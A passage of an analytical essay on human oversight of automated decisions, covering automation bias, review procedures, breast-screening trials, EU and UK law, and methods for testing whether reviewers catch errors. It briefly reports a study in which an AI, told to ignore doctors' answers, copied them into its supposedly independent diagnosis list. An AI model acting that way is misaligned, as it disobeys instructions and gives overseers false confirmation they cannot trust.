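A likely reason for the better decisions is that doctors who see the AI's answer first defer to it more, and this AI was usually worth deferring to. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians and lay people both deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. The effect on physicians was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. The same deference would do harm if the system were less accurate than the doctor.

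Judging first did not help in the last block of the heart-sound experiment, where the system was always wrong. Some participants gave up correct answers, possibly because they trusted the system's advertised accuracy. Judging first gives the reviewer an independent opinion, but she also needs a reason to keep it. A hospital that introduces the procedure while advertising an outdated accuracy figure may see little benefit.

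The doctor's answers can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases for signs that the AI had copied the doctor. When it received the doctor's answers along with the case, its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. It did this even though it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor could easily mistake such agreement for confirmation. A simple remedy is for the software to generate its analysis before it receives the doctor's answers and hide it until she has finished.

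The trial used the same cases as the earlier one, in which access to GPT-4 barely improved physicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the new workflow for the difference. That is plausible, but the doctors in the new trial were also more likely to have used generative AI before. Only 8% never had, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The 75% baseline came from the second-opinion group's own first answers. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so some of the second-opinion group's improvement may have come from thinking about the case again.

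More importantly for review, the researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, so the study doesn't show how many serious errors doctors would catch in either order. After seeing the advice, doctors in the second-opinion group made better decisions about diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and worse ones in 12, which is a good result with a strong AI.

### Explanations and warnings

Bansal and co-authors found in 2021 that explanations, which were meant to help people notice an AI's mistakes, made people more likely to accept its recommendations whether or not they were right. This lowers both the catch rate and the false override rate, so explanations can improve decisions when the AI is accurate and worsen them when it isn't. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people often treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, without evaluating its content. The MIT Solve screeners'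 response to GPT-4's reasons on subjective criteria fits this pattern.

An explanation should be more useful if it makes errors easier to find. Suppose an insurer's software rejects a claim because the policy excludes the treatment. A fluent paragraph defending the rejection takes a minute to read, and the reviewer still has to search a 40-page policy to check it. A link to the relevant clause lets her check in 20 seconds. But the link helps only with errors the clause can reveal. If the software overlooked a later amendment that covers the treatment, the clause will seem to support the rejection.

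Making checking easy isn't always enough, either. The Greek teachers had a checklist of right and wrong answers beside the proposed mark, and many still didn't fully correct the mark.

A warning about individual cases may work better, because the reviewer can then see where to spend her time. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a randomised trial with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. Each rating was the average of ratings from three language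 models of different families.

Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, since an earlier trial found that AI-trained physicians still made worse diagnoses when the advice was wrong. The result doesn't show whether the lights or the benchmark figure caused the improvement. The overall score also combines cases with good and bad advice, so physicians may have caught more errors, rejected fewer correct recommendations, or both.

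In practice, the usefulness of such lights would depend on whether the other models make different mistakes. Three independent models may spot a deliberately inserted error fairly easily. But if they all share a misconception about a rare disease, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and may trust it more than she would have with no light. In addition, half of the recommendations in the trial were faulty, far more than a hospital would tolerate from a working system. When errors are rare, most red lights could be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them.

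### Sending each case to a person or to the system

Under deferral, the reviewer doesn't check the system's output on every case. A rule decides in advance whether she or the system will handle a case. To build one, an organisation could:

1. collect past cases on which it can judge both the system's decisions and the reviewers' own
2. estimate how often each of them errs on each kind of case
3. send each new case to whichever is less likely to err, after allowing for the cost of the reviewer's time.

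The invented figures below are for a lender with 1,000 applications.

| Applicants | Number | Software's error rate | Officer's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried, with a long credit history | 700 | 4% | 10% |
| Self-employed | 200 | 15% | 12% |
| No credit history | 100 | 35% | 15% |

The software alone would make 93 errors and the officer alone 109. If the software handled the salaried applicants and the officer handled the rest, they would make 67 errors between them, and she would judge 300 applications instead of 1,000.

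The cost of the reviewer's time may change which applicants the lender should send her. Suppose judging an application costs $20 and an error costs $500. Sending her the 200 self-employed applicants would cost $4,000 and prevent six errors worth $3,000, so the lender should leave those applicants to the software. Sending her the 100 applicants without a credit history would cost $2,000 and prevent 20 errors worth $10,000.

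A real lender would have trouble filling in the table because of selective labels. The rule may also fail on novel cases. Many deferral rules rely on the system's own confidence, and a system can be confident about an applicant unlike anyone in its data. Sending unfamiliar cases to a person by default is a sensible precaution. The lender should also have both the officer and the software assess a small random sample of ordinary cases, to detect changes in either one's error rate.

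### Why radiologists gained little from AI predictions

The strongest argument for dividing cases comes from an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI used. A judgement counted as correct if it matched the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

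The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the correct answers. The predictions improved estimates when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and made them worse when it gave an intermediate one, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Access to patients' clinical histories reduced the average error in the radiologists' probability estimates by 4%. Radiologists took about 4% longer when they used the AI.

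Agarwal and colleagues trace the poor result to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment, which alone would have reduced the benefit of the predictions without making decisions worse. But they also treated the predictions as independent evidence, even though the predictions and their own judgment were based on the same X-ray.

Suppose that 10% of patients have a condition. A radiologist notices a faint shadow and estimates a 30% chance that this patient has it. The AI also gives 30%, because of the same shadow. If the AI has detected nothing else, its prediction adds no information and she should stay at 30%. If she treats the prediction as separate evidence and gives it full weight, her estimate will rise to 62%. With the much lower weight that the experiment's radiologists gave the AI, her estimate would reach about 40%, which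 is still too high.

The researchers then calculated the best way to handle each case, based on the accuracy of the AI, the unaided radiologist and the radiologist with AI at each level of the AI's prediction. They focused on airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, and assumed that a radiologist's time costs $10 a case. If missing the condition costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If missing it costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, and in most of those they shouldn't see the AI's prediction. The most accurate division of cases saved about $4.90 of time per case compared with having a radiologist read everything unaided, and its errors cost less.

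This advice depends on how the radiologists behaved. If they had combined the AI's prediction with their own information correctly, the best policy would have been to give them the AI's help in many more cases. Better training might therefore make it worthwhile for radiologists and the AI to work together. Already, 48% of the radiologists did better with the AI than without it.

The policy was also calculated from experimental data, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were getting only the AI's uncertain cases. The AI dates from 2019 and used only images. A newer system that also used the clinical history would leave the radiologist with less private information to contribute. The point about double-counting would still hold wherever the reviewer and the system rely on much of the same evidence.

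### Deciding how many people look

An automated system can also determine how much human attention a case gets while leaving the decision to people. The largest test of this is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial. In standard Swedish screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

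The table's figures for interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, and its other results come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Interval cancers are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years of a woman's last round.

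| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Few procedures both improve accuracy and save this much time. A second reader probably helps most where cancer is most likely, so the hospitals lost little by having only one radiologist read the other mammograms.

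The trial of AI-supported mammography screening ruled out an increase of 20% or more in interval cancers, as it set out to do, but it didn't establish that AI reduces them. Lund University describes the result as 12% fewer interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives a confidence interval that runs from 35% fewer to 18% more.

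The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have been diagnosed before the next screening, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Many of the extra cancers would probably have appeared later, and finding those early could save lives. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. Another 23 were in situ, meaning they had not grown into surrounding tissue.

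For the same reason, the trial's sensitivity figures need care. Gommers and colleagues report that screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. These percentages are the cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises the percentage as much as finding a dangerous one. Results from later screening rounds would help distinguish harmless cancers from dangerous ones.

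The trial also tested two changes at once, so some of the benefit may have come from the marks on the images and some from concentrating the second readings on risky cases. Since every mammogram still had at least one human reader, the comparison doesn't show how the software would have done alone.

### Limiting the reviewer's options

In another approach, the system removes the options it rates worst and the person chooses from the rest. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a computer game in which the player fights a forest fire on a grid of 100 squares. Each turn, the player puts out one burning square, and fire may spread from the others to their neighbours.

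An AI trained on the game scores every burning square from 0 for the worst choice to 1 for the best. The player can choose only squares whose scores fall within a set gap of the best score. Suppose five burning squares score 1.00, 0.95, 0.91, 0.60 and 0. If the gap is 0.10, the player chooses among the first three. A gap of 0 leaves only the top-scoring square, and a gap of 1 allows all five. The real system also adds a small random boost to the lower scores, so that results change smoothly as the gap changes and the best gap is easier to find.

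The researchers had 1,600 people play 16,000 games with different gaps. People did best with a gap of around 0.1, when they outperformed people playing without help by about 30% and the AI alone by 2.3%. This is synergy, although most of the gain over people playing alone came from the AI's skill. The 2.3% may be slightly too high because the researchers picked the best gap from the same games they used to measure the benefit.

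Narrowing the choice works without people needing to know when to trust the AI. A player can still depart from the AI's top-rated option, but she can't make the overrides it rates as disastrous. However, the AI may be wrong about which options are bad. If it gives the best square a score of 0.60, the player can't choose that square. If a funding agency used this method with software that underrates novel research, the software would remove the most unusual proposals before a reviewer saw them.

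Finding the right gap also requires a lot of feedback. The researchers designed an efficient search that tries a few settings, discards the poor ones and tests finer differences among the rest. A fire game gives a result within minutes and losing has no real consequences, but a court or an investor may wait years for each outcome and can't experiment freely with settings that might do harm. Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one "toy" task.

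### Field trials and laboratory tasks

The table compares the procedures by their likely effects. Where the studies didn't measure an effect separately, the table gives the most plausible reading of the results.

| Procedure | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Reviewer's time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Mixed results | Possibly more | More | Online task, recordings, written cases |
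| Persuasive explanations | Fewer | Fewer | Reading time | Online tasks, screening experiment |
| Warnings on individual cases | Probably more | Unclear | Unclear | Written cases |
| Deferral | More, if the rule is good | Fewer, if the rule is good | Much less | Calculation from an experiment |
| Score sets the number of readers | More cancers found | About the same | 44% fewer readings | Randomised field trial |
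| Narrowed choice | Limited by the options left | Fewer serious ones | Unclear | Online game |

The field evidence comes mostly from breast screening, and it extends beyond Sweden. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that Germany's programme also normally uses two independent radiologists. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The same review reports that Danish screening found 8.2 cancers per 1,000 with AI, up from 7.0, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% and radiologists' workload fell by a third. Neither study randomly assigned women to AI, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

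These programmes used AI in different ways. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* advises against relying on an average of the three main prospective studies, because they were designed to answer different questions. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.01 to 5.70 per 1,000. In ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist with AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. The AI alone found 98% as many as the two radiologists (95% confidence interval 93% to 104%). The success of AI-supported screening is therefore good evidence for the combined procedure, but weaker evidence that the remaining radiologist is necessary.

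Breast screening is also unusually well suited to this kind of procedure. Radiologists read thousands of similar images, most of them normal, and biopsies and follow-up reveal many of the errors. A court or grant agency has fewer cases and much less feedback, so it can't assume that a score would show equally well which cases need a second reader.

The evidence for judging first, warnings and narrowed choice still comes from online tasks, recordings, written cases and a game. Participants in those studies did not work through a full day's queue of real cases, and most worked for an hour or less. After 600 cases, reviewers may find it easy to ignore a warning light that helped them with six cases in a trial.

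## Legal duties of human review, and how to test whether a review works

Many organisations add a human reviewer because a law requires one or imposes fewer duties on organisations that have one. The main EU and UK laws mostly concern whether the reviewer has real influence over the decision. They set no minimum for how many errors she must catch, so an organisation can comply with them and still not know whether its review works.

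### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The automatic refusal of an online loan application is an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must provide its own suitable safeguards.

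Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer in name only. A lender whose employee clicks "accept" on every refusal might claim that the article doesn't apply. EU regulators responded in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which say oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

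In *OQ v Land Hessen* (December 2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a related way of avoiding the rule. A woman's loan application had failed after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

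If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, the applicant might have been unable to get an explanation, because the agency would not have owed her one and the bank generally doesn't know how the agency calculates the score. The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains.

The ruling affects loan officers who use credit scores to decide whether to refuse a loan. If they follow low scores almost every time, the score probably still counts as an automated decision despite their involvement. The court did not ban credit scoring, and it gave no percentage at which reliance on a score becomes strong. The CJEU's press release, *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023), explains that the German court still had to decide whether German law contained a valid exception.

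The EDPS recommends a similar approach for advice within a single organisation. If staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is acting on its own and apply effective oversight. The EDPS's example is a risk score that police in Durham, England, introduced in 2017. Officers formally chose whether to charge a suspect or offer a rehabilitation programme, but in practice they often followed the score. This is guidance on good practice, and the EDPS doesn't present it as an interpretation of the law.

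### The AI Act and automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies even when a person makes the final decision. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, which include many of those used in hiring, lending and public benefits. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable those people to:

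- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt it safely.

When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must also separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities are exempt where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

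The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that the Act lists by their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Awareness of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Physicians with training in AI still made worse diagnoses when a language model gave them flawed advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* also criticises the Act for concentrating on providers and so not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can display a warning, but the employer decides whether a reviewer has 72 seconds or five minutes for each case. Article 26 of the Act partly addresses this by requiring the organisation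 that uses the system to choose reviewers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*) when it left the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with looser rules. Under the new rules, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person).

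A lender could then refuse loans automatically without needing one of the three EU exceptions. It would have to tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

The new articles set no minimum review time or override rate. Instead, a government minister can make regulations, which Parliament must approve, stating that certain arrangements do or don't count as meaningful involvement. On 28 January 2026, this power was the only part of the new rules in force.

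### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, argues that laws like these often fail to protect people. His argument concerns government algorithms, though he thinks much of it applies elsewhere. It has five premises:

1. Many policies allow governments to use algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
2. This protects the public only if people can recognise and correct the algorithms' mistakes.
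3. Most research finds that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes flawed algorithms seem safe without making them safe.
5. It also shifts blame from the officials and companies responsible for an algorithm to the staff who use it.

He concludes that governments should stop treating human oversight as their main safeguard.

Green examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but together they suggest that the reviewer should understand how the algorithm works, be free to disagree with it, and consider other information.

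Green's third premise is that these conditions either fail to improve decisions or are very hard to meet. Judges are already free to disagree with risk scores, but their overrides often make decisions worse. Explanations can increase people's trust in wrong outputs. Automation bias persists even when people have been trained and told to verify the output. In London, police judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

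A court case illustrates the fourth premise. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence of the defendant, Loomis, partly because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

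For the fifth premise, he describes the wrongful arrest of a man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators did make mistakes, but they had not chosen the system.

The third premise is the most open to dispute. Green was writing in 2022 about older systems, and he acknowledges that child protection staff overrode many wrong scores. In the Dane County bail trial, the judge did better than the tool if unnecessary cash bail is considered harmful enough. But if review works in only some places, a law that assumes it always works still gives false assurance, so Green's argument doesn't depend on review failing everywhere.

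Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would have to justify the use in writing. The justification would cover whether the use violates basic rights, how much the decision depends on individual judgement, and how well the algorithm has performed in tests. If a person is to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also have to show in experiments, first with laypeople and then with practitioners, that people can oversee it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval to use surveillance technology.

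### Replies to Green

One argument for human review, apart from accuracy, is that it protects rights such as the GDPR's right to contest a decision. This is a good reason to keep appeals, but it doesn't justify presenting a reviewer as a way to catch errors when nobody has checked whether she catches them. Green objects that policymakers invoke dignity and human rights but rarely cite evidence that oversight advances them. He also points out that a right to human intervention burdens people who have already been harmed, many of whom don't know about the right or can't use it.

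Another reply is that better design can repair review. Green accepts that some improvement is likely and mentions judging first, training, and written reasons for overrides. He doubts this will be enough, because governments adopt algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check them. But a less accurate reviewer can still improve a system's decisions, which weakens his objection. The Swedish breast-screening trial is further evidence that a well-designed procedure can work. However, the hospitals tested that procedure on about 106,000 women, and Green wants agencies to have this kind of evidence.

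His remaining objection is about justice, which better design would not answer. If a surveillance system is unjust, a reviewer who corrects all its false matches makes it more effective and harder to argue against.

Green's proposal also depends on people's judgement. A city council may be no better than a caseworker at recognising a poor algorithm, and he admits that getting the public to take part effectively is an unsolved problem. When he wrote, he knew of no policy that required agencies to test how people work with an algorithm before adopting it, so his full procedure had no track record.

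### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure for an organisation to report is how often its reviewers override the system. Suppose a system gets 1,900 of 2,000 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer overrides 100 of the 2,000, or 5%. The number of correct decisions after her review depends entirely on which 100 she overrides.

| Which outputs she overrides | Errors caught | Correct outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
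|---|---|---|---|
| Only wrong ones | 100 | 0 | 100% |
| Mostly wrong ones | 60 | 40 | 96% |
| A random selection | 5 | 95 | 90.5% |
| Only correct ones | 0 | 100 | 90% |

With no review, accuracy would be 95%. The same override rate can therefore mean that she catches every error or none.

According to Green, EU and UK regulators warn in guidance that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. An organisation might respond by setting a target for overrides, which a reviewer could meet by overriding decisions at random. Such a target would do more harm the more accurate the system was.

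### Planting known errors

Seeded errors can show which row of the table a reviewer belongs in. A lender could take old applications with known outcomes, attach a wrong recommendation to some and a correct one to others, and mix them into a loan officer's daily queue. It could then estimate her catch rate and false override rate from her responses. The lender must remove these cases before any decision takes effect.

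The test needs many seeded errors to estimate the officer's catch rate precisely. If she corrects 4 of 10, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If she corrects 80 of 200, the range narrows to between 33% and 47%.

Measuring the false override rate takes an even larger sample. If the system is 95% accurate and the officer's catch rate is 40%, review improves accuracy only if she wrongly overrides fewer than 2.1% of correct outputs. If she wrongly overrides 2 of 200 correct outputs, her rate appears to be 1%, but it could be as high as 3.6%. If she wrongly overrides 20 of 2,000, the plausible range is 0.6% to 1.5%, which is low enough for review to improve accuracy even if her catch rate is really only 33%.

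Seeded errors measure only how well reviewers catch the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant. A wrong salary figure may be much easier to spot than a subtle error about an unusual business. The lender also knows the outcome only for people who once received a loan, who may be easier to judge than the people it usually refuses. Planting errors also makes errors more common. If 1% of real outputs are wrong and the lender adds as many seeded errors, the officer sees twice as many mistakes and may become more alert. Her measured catch rate would then be higher than her rate on days without seeded errors, though the added alertness could be a reason to keep planting them permanently.

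### Judging a sample again

In a blind re-review, a second person judges a random sample of finished cases without seeing the system's output or the first reviewer's decision. This measures how often someone working independently would have decided differently. It works even when nobody will ever learn the right answer.

The organisation should also have a third person judge the same cases blind, because people disagree even when no system is involved. Suppose the second person differs from the original decision in 60 of 300 cases. If the two blind reviewers also differ from each other in about 60, the original decisions are no more unusual than any other reviewer's. If they differ in only 15, something, probably the system's output, has pulled the original decisions away from what people would decide on their own.

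That influence could be good or bad. The system may have steered the first reviewer to the right answer, or the blind reviewers may all share a mistaken habit. If outcomes eventually become known, the organisation can check who was right. Otherwise, the test can show that the system influenced the first reviewer, but not whether that reviewer was wrong.

### Leaving some cases unreviewed

An organisation can measure the effect of review by sending a random half of its cases to a reviewer and letting the system's output take effect in the rest. Since the two halves are otherwise alike, any systematic difference in results comes from the review, including side effects such as delays.

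The Dane County bail trial tested whether the tool helped the judge. A trial of whether the judge improves on the tool would need a group of cases that the tool decides alone.

Suppose a benefits agency audits 1,000 cases from each half and finds 50 wrong decisions without review and 38 with it. The error rate is 1.2 percentage points lower with review, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.6 to 3.0, so review may have done nothing. If the agency audited 5,000 cases from each half and found the same error rates, the interval would be about 0.4 to 2.0.

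A cheaper version focuses on the overrides, since review can't change the outcome when the reviewer agrees with the system. When a loan officer refuses people whom the software would have approved, the lender can't observe whether they would have repaid, which is the selective labels problem. To find out, the lender could make loans to a random sample of these people. If 30 of 50 default, about 60% of the officer's refusals were right, but the plausible range is 45% to 74%, so the lender would need a larger sample to be confident that most were right.

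These tests are unacceptable where an unreviewed error could kill someone, and Article 22 may forbid them. An organisation that has to review every case can still randomise how it reviews them, for example by assigning one reader to some cases and two to others, or by allowing 72 seconds for some and five minutes for others.

### Changing the score that readers see

An organisation can also randomly vary the score reviewers see to test whether it influences them. A deliberately false low score could harm the person it describes. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, avoided this by using two models of similar accuracy that often disagreed about the same person.

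They ran the experiment at a selective US university in the 2021–22 admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications. Both models predicted the chance of admission from the same kinds of information, but one was trained on one year of past decisions and the other on two. For each applicant, the researchers randomly chose one model and showed admissions officers its score, from 1 to 10. The officers didn't know which model had produced it. The models gave different scores to 73% of applicants, and the average gap across all applicants was about 1.5 points.

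Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing officers the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The officers therefore don't seem to have followed the score mechanically. Lee and colleagues conclude that the choice of score had little effect on the officers' decisions.

That conclusion is a little strong. The data rule out an effect of more than about 1 percentage point, but only about 4% of these applicants got in. An increase from 4% to 5% would mean a quarter more admissions, which would matter to the applicants. Many of the score changes were also small, so the result is weaker evidence of how officers would respond to a change from 3 to 9.

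Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the officers ignored the score or used it but sensibly disregarded differences of a point or two. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and used no cut-off. MIT Solve's screeners, by contrast, received explicit recommendations to pass or fail a proposal, which clearly changed their decisions.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the officers corrected the models' mistakes, since there is no agreed right answer in admissions. A reviewer who ignores every score would pass this test, but the system would be of no use to her. An organisation that can identify some errors should therefore test whether reviewers respond to score changes caused by a relevant fact but not to those caused by an arbitrary choice of model.

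### When reviewers get used to a system

A one-week test may not predict how reviewers will behave after a year. They may learn where the system fails, start accepting everything it produces, or tire of false alarms and ignore the system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes.

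They propose measuring four effects, which require four groups of reviewers. The accuracy figures in this example are invented.

| Group | Months 1 to 5 | Month 6 | Right in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never assisted | No system | No system | 80% |
| Newly assisted | No system | System | 88% |
| Always assisted | System | System | 84% |
| Assistance withdrawn | System | No system | 76% |

The immediate effect is the gain from seeing the system's output for the first time, here 88 − 80 = 8 percentage points. The habituation effect is the change after long exposure, 84 − 88 = −4 points. Their sum is the global effect, the gain from using the system all along rather than never having it, which is 4 points. The skilling effect is the difference between people who have lost the system and people who never had it, 76 − 80 = −4 points, which suggests that the first group has lost skill.

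An ordinary trial that compared only the never-assisted and always-assisted groups would show a gain of 4 points. It would not show that the gain had halved or that staff now did worse without the system. The Polish colonoscopy study had no never-assisted group.

Wang and Baiocchi's "stepped double wedge" design randomly assigns some people to have the system throughout and some never to have it, while others start or stop using it at different times. Many trials instead randomise each case, so the same doctor sees the system's output for some patients but not others. This can give the wrong answer, because every doctor in these trials is partly used to the system.

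Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of this mistake for a simple model in which exposure makes people more likely to agree with the system, whether or not it is right. In a long trial, the estimate of the global effect is off by

−(1 − *p*)(2*a* − 1)*β*

where *p* is the share of cases with assistance, *a* is the system's accuracy, and *β* is how much constant exposure raises the chance of agreement. Suppose the system is 90% accurate and constant exposure raises agreement by 20 percentage points. Accuracy then rises by 16 points, because most of the outputs people newly accept are correct. If the trial provides assistance in half the cases, people get only half as used to the system, and the trial misses 8 of those 16 points. With a system that was right less than half the time, growing agreement would do harm, and the trial would understate it.

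The new design needs many reviewers because it compares them with one another and they vary in ability. In one set of simulations based on this model, it needed more than about 175 decision-makers to give more accurate estimates than case-by-case randomisation when exposure had a strong effect, and more than about 3,700 when the effect was weak. A hospital with 20 radiologists would have to work with other hospitals or use a simpler comparison. The method also assumes that the system stays the same throughout and that reviewers don't influence one another. Neither is likely when a whole office uses a language model that its developer keeps updating.

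Wang and Baiocchi randomise access to the system, not whether a person reviews its output. An agency could still use their design to study review by planting errors in the outputs given to two groups: staff who are new to the system and staff who have used it for a long time. If the long-term users make worse decisions, the planted errors can help explain why. Staff who have begun to accept everything will catch fewer errors and wrongly change fewer correct outputs, while staff who have begun to ignore the system will wrongly change more correct outputs.
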